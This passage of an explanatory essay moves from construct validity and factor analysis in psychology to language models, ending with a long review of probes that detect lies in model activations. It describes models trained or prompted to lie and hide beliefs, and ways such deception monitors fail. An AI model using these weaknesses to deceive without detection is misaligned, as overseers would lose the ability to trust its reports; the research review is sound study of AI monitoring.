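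The theory also predicts when anxiety should impair performance, because drive multiplies the habits behind wrong responses too. If the right response has a habit strength of 20 and a competing wrong one has 40, raising the drive from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the wrong response's lead from 10 to 16. Anxious people should therefore do worse than calm people at the start of such a task, and better once practice has made the right response stronger than the wrong one. Zinbarg and Revelle judged that most of the evidence supported the Spences' predictions, though they cited contrary studies. They also noted that, according to the Spences, the difference depended on some stress, such as an unpleasant stimulus or instructions that made people feel their worth was at stake.

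Caulfield, McAuley and Servatius (2013), in *Facilitated acquisition of eyeblink conditioning in those vulnerable to anxiety disorders*, ran a modern version with 174 students. They replaced Taylor's scale with a newer questionnaire that separately scores how anxious people generally feel (trait anxiety) and how anxious they feel at the moment (state anxiety). The students also completed four scales of inhibition, the tendency to avoid unfamiliar people and situations. They then heard a half-second tone paired with the air puff 45 times while watching a muted film. The experimenters discarded 57 students' data, some because the students could not stay alert.

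Among the other 117 students, those in the upper half for trait anxiety learned faster than those in the lower half. So did those in the upper half on one of the four inhibition scales. State anxiety and the other three scales did not separate fast learners from slow ones.

Trait anxiety correlated only weakly with the total number of conditioned blinks, at 0.186. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which here is about 3.5%. The size of a student's ordinary blink in response to the air puff was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.343, and Caulfield and colleagues allowed for it in their comparisons.

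Other studies had mixed results. In *Enhanced conditioned eyeblink response acquisition and proactive interference in anxiety vulnerable individuals* (2012), Holloway, Trivedi and colleagues also found that learning over the session differed with vulnerability to anxiety. But in a study of veterans that Caulfield and colleagues discuss, a scale of childhood inhibition separated fast and slow learners while the matching adult scale did not, the reverse of the result with the students. In *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* (2019), Allen, Myers and colleagues describe an experiment in which socially inhibited people conditioned faster than others. People prone to negative emotions did not, although one might expect that group to include anxious people.

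The anxiety score is therefore linked to something outside the questionnaire, and research might not have found this link. But the link is far too weak to predict how one student will do, and it does not show that drive is the reason. The psychologist Hans Eysenck, for example, predicted that introverts would condition faster because they are more aroused, and some anxious people are also introverts, so introversion might explain some of the link.

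### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how a psychologist could decide between interpretations of a test. They imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to interpret X. But if a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

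Further facts can help. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, at 0.55 with how much their thinking is disrupted by painful shocks, and at 0.68 with Taylor's scale. It barely correlates with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should correlate with career aims, so the weak correlation with them counts against the critic.

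Cronbach and Meehl called the laws in which a construct occurs its *nomological network*, from the Greek word for law. These laws may connect observations with each other, constructs with observations, or constructs with each other. On this view, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws that involve it. Some of the laws must involve observations, but a construct may be connected to observations only through other constructs. Since psychologists know only some of the laws, the meaning of "anxiety" is still partly vague.

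The network also determines when two procedures measure the same thing. Physicists use different methods to measure the sun and a gas in a laboratory, but they call both results temperature because their theory ties both methods to one quantity. Under Bridgman's strict doctrine, each method would define a separate concept.

One of Cronbach and Meehl's real examples was a personality scale called "psychopathic deviate", developed with hospital patients. Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high on it. So did professional actors, and school pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl challenged readers to write a short description of behaviour that would cover both the hunters and the actors. Yet they thought any clinician who knew the scale could have used a rough theory of the trait to guess these results. They argued that the theory made predictions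 that no list of the original symptoms would have made.

### Several traits and several methods

Scores on two tests may correlate only because the tests use the same method. People who tend to agree with any statement, for example, will score high on every questionnaire where agreement counts as a symptom. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed that researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and set out all the correlations in a matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly, and more strongly than measures of different traits, even ones that share a method.

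Caulfield and colleagues' four inhibition scales make a small matrix of this kind. Two research teams had each written one scale about adulthood and one about childhood. With the teams' questionnaires labelled A and B, the correlations among the 174 students were:

| | Adult, A | Childhood, A | Adult, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Childhood, A** | 0.306 | | |
| **Adult, B** | **0.615** | 0.411 | |
| **Childhood, B** | 0.274 | **0.602** | 0.507 |

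The bold figures are the correlations between the two questionnaires' measures of the same period of life. Both are higher than the other four figures, so the scales pass. If the two A scales had correlated at 0.7, a critic could have said that they reflected A's style of questioning more than the period they covered.

This test was easy to pass because all four scores came from students describing themselves in one sitting. Students who are shy now may remember a shy childhood even if they didn't have one. A harder test would include a more distinct method, such as ratings by parents or friends.

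Passing also did not make the scales interchangeable. A's adult scale separated fast from slow learners in the blink experiment, but B's did not. The squared correlation between the two scales is 0.38, so they share only 38% of their variance, and A's scale may measure something relevant to conditioning that B's does not. The difference could also be due to chance, since one of two similar measures often reaches statistical significance when the other falls short.

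### Counting what a factor model can predict

Intelligence researchers had an older and more exact way of testing whether several measures reflect one construct. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman developed *factor analysis* to study this pattern, which he explained by a single general ability. In the one-factor model, a person's score on test *i* is

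*X*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ

Here *η* is the person's value on the unobserved factor. The *loading*, *λ*ᵢ, is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *ε*ᵢ is everything else that affects the score. Researchers usually rescale the scores and the factor so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the *ε* terms are unrelated to the factor and to one another, two tests can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

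*r*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ

Suppose that the loadings are 0.6 for vocabulary, 0.8 for reasoning, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.5 for memory. The correlations are then:

| | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| **Reasoning** | | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| **Arithmetic** | | | 0.35 |

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. Whether this is possible depends on the number of tests:

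| Tests | Correlations | Loadings to find | Constraints left to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 9 |

One test fixes nothing. A "vocabulary factor" that a researcher infers from a vocabulary test alone is in the same position as the thirst of a rat that an observer has only seen drink. With two tests, the correlation of 0.48 could come from loadings of 0.6 and 0.8, or of 0.5 and 0.96, or of many other pairs. Three tests are just enough. To find the loading for vocabulary, the researcher multiplies its two correlations and divides by the third:

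*λ*₁² = (0.48 × 0.42) / 0.56 = 0.36

The loading is therefore 0.6. But the researcher has used all three correlations to find the three loadings, so the model has almost no chance to fail. (A few sets of correlations would require a loading above 1, which is impossible.)

With four tests, the model can fail. There are three ways to divide the tests into two pairs, and for each the researcher can multiply the two correlations:

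- vocabulary with reasoning, and arithmetic with memory: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary with arithmetic, and reasoning with memory: 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168
- vocabulary with memory, and reasoning with arithmetic: 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168

Each product contains all four loadings once, so the three products must be equal, apart from sampling error. This gives two constraints, that the first product equals the second and that the second equals the third. If arithmetic and memory correlated at 0.55 instead of 0.35, perhaps because both tests used strings of digits, the first product would be 0.264 and a single factor could not explain the results. This is the same kind of check as Miller's for thirst, but it uses differences between people instead of differences between treatments.

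The factor can therefore explain a pattern of correlations without circularity. Whether it can explain one person's score depends on which tests were used to estimate that person's ability. An estimate from the vocabulary test alone cannot explain the vocabulary score, but an estimate from the other tests does predict it, if only loosely. People who are 2 standard deviations above average on the factor should average 1.2 above on vocabulary, but their scores will typically vary around that average by 0.8.

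### Why a good fit does not establish a cause

If a model passes this test, the correlations have the pattern that one common cause would produce, but other arrangements can produce the same pattern. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed one for intelligence, the *mutualism model*, in which there is no general ability. Separate abilities help one another grow, as when a child with a large vocabulary gets more out of an arithmetic lesson.

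A simplified version shows how this could mislead a researcher. Let each of four abilities, *x*ᵢ, have its own independent endowment, *a*ᵢ, and let each ability settle at

*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + 0.2 × (the sum of the other three abilities)

A child with one extra unit of the endowment for vocabulary ends up 1.25 units higher in vocabulary and about 0.42 units higher in each of the other abilities. If the four endowments vary equally across children, every pair of abilities has a correlation of 2/3. The three products are all 4/9, and a one-factor model fits perfectly, with loadings of about 0.82. The correlations alone therefore cannot show that the general ability does not exist.

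Anxiety may be a real case of this kind. VanderWeele notes in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* that questions about anxiety and depression often seem to measure a single factor, although there is considerable evidence that each condition can bring on the other. When two factors affect each other for long enough, researchers may be unable to distinguish them using a survey taken at one time. VanderWeele concludes that, where such effects are possible, researchers learn essentially nothing about the number of factors from finding only one in such a survey.

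Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, add that it is uncertain even whether a latent variable is continuous or categorical. The correlations that support five personality factors, on which people differ by degree, are equally consistent with six distinct types of people.

Borsboom and colleagues' main argument is that, even if a factor exists, a factor model describes differences between people and need not describe any process within a person. They imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test in which he has to give the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the item, tries some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence plays no part in any step. It helps explain only why Einstein solves more of these items than another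 person does.

Height can explain both a change in what one person can reach and a difference between what two people can reach. Einstein could reach a higher shelf if he wore platform shoes, and a taller person in his place could reach it too. Nobody has shown that intelligence works this way. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which most individuals had different factor structures, yet a model with only one or two factors fitted the differences between them very well.

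They accept that differences in an unobserved variable could cause differences in scores between groups of people. But they warn that "circularity looms" even in this case, since researchers can seldom identify the variable without using the tests whose results it is supposed to cause.

Their distinction reveals an assumption in the blink experiments. In Hull's theory, drive rises and falls within one animal. Spence treated differences between students' questionnaire scores as differences in drive, which assumes that a calm student who became anxious would condition like a student who is always anxious. Comparing students with high and low scores cannot test this assumption. An experimenter would have to make randomly chosen students anxious and see how they conditioned.

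### A test of the causal reading

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, found a way to test the causal claim even though nobody can observe the factor. They call a factor *structural* if outside influences affect the test scores only through the factor, and if the scores themselves affect nothing else. Let *Z* be any other variable, such as whether a person took a course. If the factor is structural, then for every test *i*,

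(difference in average *X*ᵢ between the two groups) / *λ*ᵢ

must be the same. For example, suppose a course raises general ability by half a standard deviation. With the loadings used earlier, the scores for vocabulary, reasoning, arithmetic and memory should rise by 0.30, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Dividing each rise by its loading gives 0.5 every time. If the course raises vocabulary by 0.30 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the results are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the factor is not structural, however well it fits the correlations.

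This test would detect the mutualism in the imaginary case, where an extra unit of the vocabulary endowment raises vocabulary three times as much as it raises the other abilities, although all four loadings are equal.

*Z* can also be something that happens later. VanderWeele describes an application to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used set of five statements that seems to measure one factor. In a study of 12,998 people with an average age of 66, those in the top third for satisfaction were 0.74 times as likely to die in the next four years as those in the bottom third, after adjustment for many other characteristics. But the individual statements gave different ratios, such as 0.72 for "I am satisfied with my life" and 0.98 for "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing".

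A statement with a low loading should have a weaker relation to mortality, so these ratios alone do not refute a single cause. The formal test takes the loadings into account, and its result would arise by chance about once in 90 billion samples if the factor were structural. VanderWeele concludes that no single underlying quantity of life satisfaction accounts for the relation between these answers and mortality, though the scale may still be a reasonable summary. The test does not show which alternative is correct. The statements may reflect several conditions that affect health differently, or several factors may affect one another.

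### What keeps a whole network from being circular

The claims in a network depend on one another. Spence's argument that Taylor's scale measures drive relied on the claim that drive increases conditioned blinking, and his argument for that claim in people relied on the scale measuring drive. A critic could say that this reasoning is still circular and only involves more claims.

Clark (1983), in *Hypothetical Constructs, Circular Reasoning, and Criteria*, replied that critics who make the circularity charge mistakenly require each claim about a construct to have empirical support independent of the rest of the theory. He found the same requirement behind the view that a construct is meaningless without an observable criterion.

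The factor model illustrates why the demand is too strong. A researcher can get the loading for vocabulary from the correlation of 0.48 only by assuming the loading for reasoning, and vice versa. With just those two tests, the argument would be circular. With four tests, the researcher still cannot check any loading separately, but the six correlations may not fit the four loadings taken together. Spence's two claims could also be tested together, because they jointly implied that high scorers would blink more, and the students might not have done so.

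Clark's reply shows that a network need not be circular, but its defenders can make it circular by changing it after every failure. The researcher who finds a correlation of 0.55 between arithmetic and memory, for example, could save the model by supposing that these two tests share something besides general ability. This may well be true, but it adds an unknown quantity and so removes one of the two constraints. A second addition removes the other, and the model will then fit almost any results.

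To guard against circularity, Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who changes a test or theory after a failed prediction to collect new data. Otherwise the revised version may fit only the peculiarities of the results that prompted it. A prediction can fail because the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was faulty, and they left it to the investigator to judge which. They wrote that "this way lies delusion" for a test developer who always blames the theory, unless the developer goes on to work with a better one.

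Eysenck's work on introversion followed this rule. Many experiments had failed to find that introverts condition faster than extraverts. When he reviewed the research, he noticed that the successful experiments tended to use weak stimuli, to omit the air puff on some trials, or to require people to tell one signal from another. He revised his theory to fit these results, so they could not also serve as a test of it. In 1972 Eysenck and a colleague tested the revised theory on new data and found that omitting the puff mattered less than the other conditions. Because part of the revision did badly in this test, it was not merely a way of protecting the theory. The Spences' condition about stress also needs testing on new data, since it helps their theory only if new experiments show that stress makes the difference appear.

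Cronbach and Meehl also explained that predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence because each relies on a largely separate part of the network, so a rival theory is less likely to predict them all. An anxiety scale's correlation with conditioned blinking is better evidence for the scale than a much higher correlation with a second questionnaire.

### Language models in place of people

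Researchers have applied factor analysis to language models' scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Each model takes the place of a person, and each benchmark takes the place of a test.

In *metabench* (2025), Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues used results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks covering areas such as school science, arithmetic, general knowledge and common sense. They selected the most informative questions, less than 3% of the total, and used them to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. They found a single factor behind the six estimates. The models' ranking by this factor had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by total benchmark score.

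That correlation shows that a short test can stand in for a long one, but it is poor evidence for a general ability, because the factor and the total both come from answers to the same benchmarks. The finding that one factor was enough is better evidence, because a one-factor model of six tests imposes nine constraints that the results could have violated.

But many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so the 5,000 models, unlike 5,000 unrelated people, may resemble one another because of shared ancestry. The six benchmarks have also become too easy for the strongest models to differ much in their scores, and the factor mostly describes differences among older or smaller models.

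The factor may also summarise model size and the amount of training text, since larger models trained on more text tend to do better on most benchmarks. That would link the factor to conditions an investigator can know before a model answers any questions. It would not show that size and training raise scores through one general ability.

Investigators can test whether the factor is structural more directly with models than with people. They could train one model further on arithmetic and divide the change in each benchmark score by its loading, as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test requires. If only the arithmetic score improved, the factor would not be structural. Borsboom and colleagues' argument also applies, because a factor that describes how thousands of models differ need not correspond to anything inside one of them.

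## Classifiers that read a state from a network's activations

Researchers can look at a single language model's activations to find out what state it is in while it gives one answer. They often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "deceptive" or "honest", from the activations.

Probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Most researchers then wanted to know whether activations contained information about language, such as which words were nouns. Many now use probes to look for lies. They usually count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and they take the model's belief to be what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

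### Training a deception probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model from Google. They adapted a recipe by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues:

1. Collect about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Tell the model, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." Then insert one of the statements as if the model had written it. Do the same with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
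3. Drop the last five tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the statement breaks off before it becomes true or false.
4. Record the activations at one layer and average them over the remaining tokens.
5. Train a classifier to tell which of the two instructions the model received.

The inserted words are the same in both cases, so only the instruction can make the activations differ. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies the activations *a* by a list of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the resulting score into a probability:

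*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives a probability *p* of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* close to 1 for the deceptive instruction and close to 0 for the honest one. After training, the weights *w* are called the "deception direction".

Natarajan and colleagues tested this probe on ten sets of answers that the model had written itself. They measured its success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.984 on a game in which the model had instructions to lie, but only 0.374 on questions that put the model under pressure to lie, so on those questions it tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones. In one of these cases, the model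 played a Boeing spokesperson and told the truth about faulty software, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They concluded that such probes detect the intent to deceive. But they had trained the classifier to tell two instructions apart, so we should expect the wording of the instructions to matter, and the result does not support the surplus meaning of "intent".

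### Where the labels come from

The labels in that recipe came from the instructions, but labels can also come from facts about the world. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier probe trained on true and false statements about where cities are and what Spanish words mean. Each label depended on whether the statement was true, regardless of what the model did.

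Other probes take their labels from the model's own behaviour. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained one of their comparison probes on 3,285 answers that a Llama model, from Meta, had written, of which 1,634 were lies. Suppose that a researcher uses such a probe to explain a lie:

1. The model lied because its deception direction was active.
2. "Its deception direction was active" means that its activations resembled those that had accompanied its lies.
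3. The model therefore lied because it was in a state like the ones in which it lies.

This repeats the label, as "thirsty" did when it meant "in whatever state makes a rat drink". The score is still observed, but the deception it supposedly measures is a response-inferred construct.

When the labels used to train the probe come from instructions, the explanation becomes "it lied because its activations resembled those that follow an instruction to deceive". This explanation could be false, and it links the state to an earlier condition, as hours without water did for thirst. If somebody had told the model to lie, Skinner could leave out the activations and say that it lied because it was told to. The probe can add more to the explanation when nobody gave such an instruction.

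Labelling statements by whether they are true also avoids the circularity. But probes trained on these labels usually read the activations at the end of a statement, after the model has written it. A high score may then reflect the false statement itself, which cannot have caused the model to write it.

### How much a direction can fit

A probe's perfect score on its training answers means very little if there are fewer answers than activations. In *d* dimensions, a linear classifier has *d* weights and one constant, so there are *d* + 1 numbers to adjust. Suppose that the researcher wants a score of +1 for every answer labelled deceptive and −1 for every other answer. Each answer gives one equation:

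*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*_d*a*_d + *b* = +1 or −1

With up to *d* + 1 answers, these equations have a solution for every set of labels if the points are in *general position*. For three points, this means they do not lie on one line, and for four, they do not lie on one plane. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three such points in all eight ways of labelling them, but it cannot separate the four corners of a square when opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners have different ones.

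Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 answers. A researcher could toss a coin for each answer, label the heads "deceptive", and find a direction that separates them perfectly from the tails. Even with 8,194 answers, the probe could fit half of all possible labellings.

With 400 answers, there are 400 equations and 4,097 unknowns, which leaves 3,697 dimensions in which the solution can vary. Very different directions can therefore give exactly the same scores on the training answers. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, which selects one of these directions, but a direction with small weights is not necessarily more related to deception. The same problem arises when a researcher tries to find two factor loadings from one correlation.

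### What held-out answers add

The usual remedy is to test the probe on *held-out* answers, meaning answers not used in training. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss would get about half of them right. If a probe gets 90 out of 100 right, luck is not a plausible explanation, so something in the activations correlates with the label. But anything else that correlates with the label in the training answers will usually also correlate with it in held-out answers from the same source.

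Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to show how far a probe can mislead. The model sees a secret number, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewards the model for telling allies the true number and rivals the other one. On ally trials, the true number and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on those trials are the same probe. On rival trials the two are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC is *x* for the truth, it must be 1 − *x* for the prescribed answer.

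Jayabahu trained versions of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Another probe, trained on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 on the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples, and it may simply have read a retained copy of the number in the prompt. But the truth was still readable from the activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost it.

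Testing on held-out ally trials could not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. McGinnies's experiment with taboo words had the same difficulty, because participants always spoke the word they saw. The crossed experiment separated seeing from saying, and training on rival trials similarly separates truth from the prescribed answer.

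A classifier's accuracy on held-out data also doesn't show whether the state it reads causes the network's behaviour. A falling barometer, for example, predicts rain on new days without causing it.

### Selecting and measuring with the same data

Brain-imaging researchers have sometimes used the same data to select a region of the brain and to measure an effect in it. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels. Suppose a researcher scans 16 people, gives them an anxiety questionnaire, and compares their scores with activity in 10,000 voxels that have nothing to do with anxiety. By chance, about 70 of the voxels will have a correlation with the scores above 0.6. If the researcher selects those voxels and reports their average correlation in the same 16 people, it has to be above 0.6, even though it would be close to zero in 16 new people.

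*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists analyses of this kind among the reasons some studies reported spuriously large correlations between brains and behaviour. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions because it tested many voxels without allowing for the number of tests. A statistical correction removes that error, but a correlation inflated by selection has to be estimated again on new data.

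Choosing among probes can inflate results in the same way. For each of ten sets of answers, Natarajan and colleagues tested probes trained with instructions about different kinds of deception and reported the best one. These best probes had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe. They presented this as a ceiling because they had chosen each probe by its result. A single probe that they chose using separate answers averaged 0.721. When they split each set in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choice was only partly luck.

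### Random labels and untrained networks

A probe's success on held-out data can still come mostly from the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can predict these labels correctly only by recognising words and memorising their labels, which also works on held-out sentences because the same words recur.

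A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, since it did nearly as well on labels that had nothing to do with grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that this control does not resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is just to memorise it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained network, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

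Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states would lead to success. Some positions in the text succeed more often than others, so a probe could make this prediction from a state's position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

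An untrained network, whose weights are still random, provides another comparison. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers to predict parts of speech and a finer set of grammatical categories. Untrained networks came within 3 percentage points of the best trained ones on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer categories. When the classifiers had only 1% of the training data, the untrained networks did worse than giving each word its most common label. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers had been memorising combinations of neighbouring words, and found that untrained networks preserved the identity of those words better than any trained network did.

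*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for BERT, a later language model. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could still tell positive from negative sentences to some extent when BERT's weights were random. Random weights scramble words such as "awful" without erasing them. A probe may therefore correctly detect information in the activations even though the network never learned anything about it.

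### New kinds of lie

A harder test uses lies that differ from those in training. Von Klinski and colleagues asked three models to play 15 characters who deny well-known facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then tested eight earlier probes and one of their own.

In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by noticing which prompt the model had received. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. A third test used simple questions with a required format. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers were "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

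| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Only false answers obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, and orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

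The first four probes have similar scores in the first column. The last column suggests that they partly measured whether the model was obeying, which usually coincides with telling the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the fifth probe on extra examples in which obeying meant giving a false answer, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, as they acknowledge. Its 0.976 in the middle column is better evidence, because its training data contained no characters of the kind tested there.

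Al Zami and colleagues controlled for another shortcut, the wording of the answer. In one set of lies, models deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question that they could answer in earlier tests. On Llama, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking at any activations. The researchers therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, these included 78 lies and 112 honest replies. Directions made by subtracting the average activations of honest characters from those of deceptive ones then separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions did.

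They had more success with a direction based on what the model knew. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denials after both. They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones to get a "knowledge direction". It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. A classifier given only the text of the questions could distinguish the two sets 95% of the time, so they also differed in ways other than whether the model knew the answer.

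### Lies that come from training

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something. One treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Such training makes lies hard to label, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying or might have come to believe it. To call its answer a lie, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity.

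They reduced the problem by looking for the belief in other responses. They kept only answers for which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. They also set tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, which uses "allée" if the speaker is a woman. On such questions, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time.

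The probes did much worse on these models than on models that lied because a prompt told them to. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" A second language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning.

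### Removing the information

If a network uses some information, removing it should change what the network does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's activations and deleted the direction it found. They repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could beat a simple guess, then tested whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

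| Information | Probe's accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the information | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.00% | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.50% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |

The probes could read where phrases start almost as well as they could read the part of speech. But removing the information about phrase starts did no harm, so BERT was apparently not using it at that layer. The control matters most for grammatical relations, because Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of 768 dimensions to remove them, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage.

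*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared this method with two newer ways of removing information. Random deletions did more damage than the original method in two cases out of three, but not more than the newer methods, which remove information more precisely. By Elazar and colleagues' own standard, the original method's results in those cases would not be evidence that the network used the information.

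The direction in a network's activations that is best for reading a piece of information may also have little influence on the network's behaviour. In Jayabahu's game, one model always lied to rivals, though the truth could be read perfectly along one direction in its activations. Pushing the activations along that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### Information that is present and information that is used

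Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, drew on neuroscience to propose five principles for explaining how a network works. Researchers should treat their choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a direction, as a hypothesis. They should also find out whether the network uses the information it contains, what each part does, how these functions fit together, and what stays the same in other conditions or other copies of the network. Hu and colleagues add that all such findings depend on how researchers take measurements.

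The distinction between information that is present and information that is used matters most for probes. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision. Researchers can read the category of a picture, such as "animal", from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the picture. A probe may likewise read information that plays no part in the lie, even if its labels come from instructions, it performs well on held-out data and it does much better than with random labels. The explanation "it lied because this direction was active" would then be false, even though it wouldn't be circular.

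*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point by ranking claims about what a network represents. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of the ranking. Researchers must change the activations and measure the effect on behaviour to support a claim near the top.

Even an intervention that changes behaviour shows only that a part matters, not what it does. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage there. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that the region feeds into. Parts of a neural network can also compensate for one another when researchers disable one of them.

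### Do new lies do for probes what new situations did for rewards?

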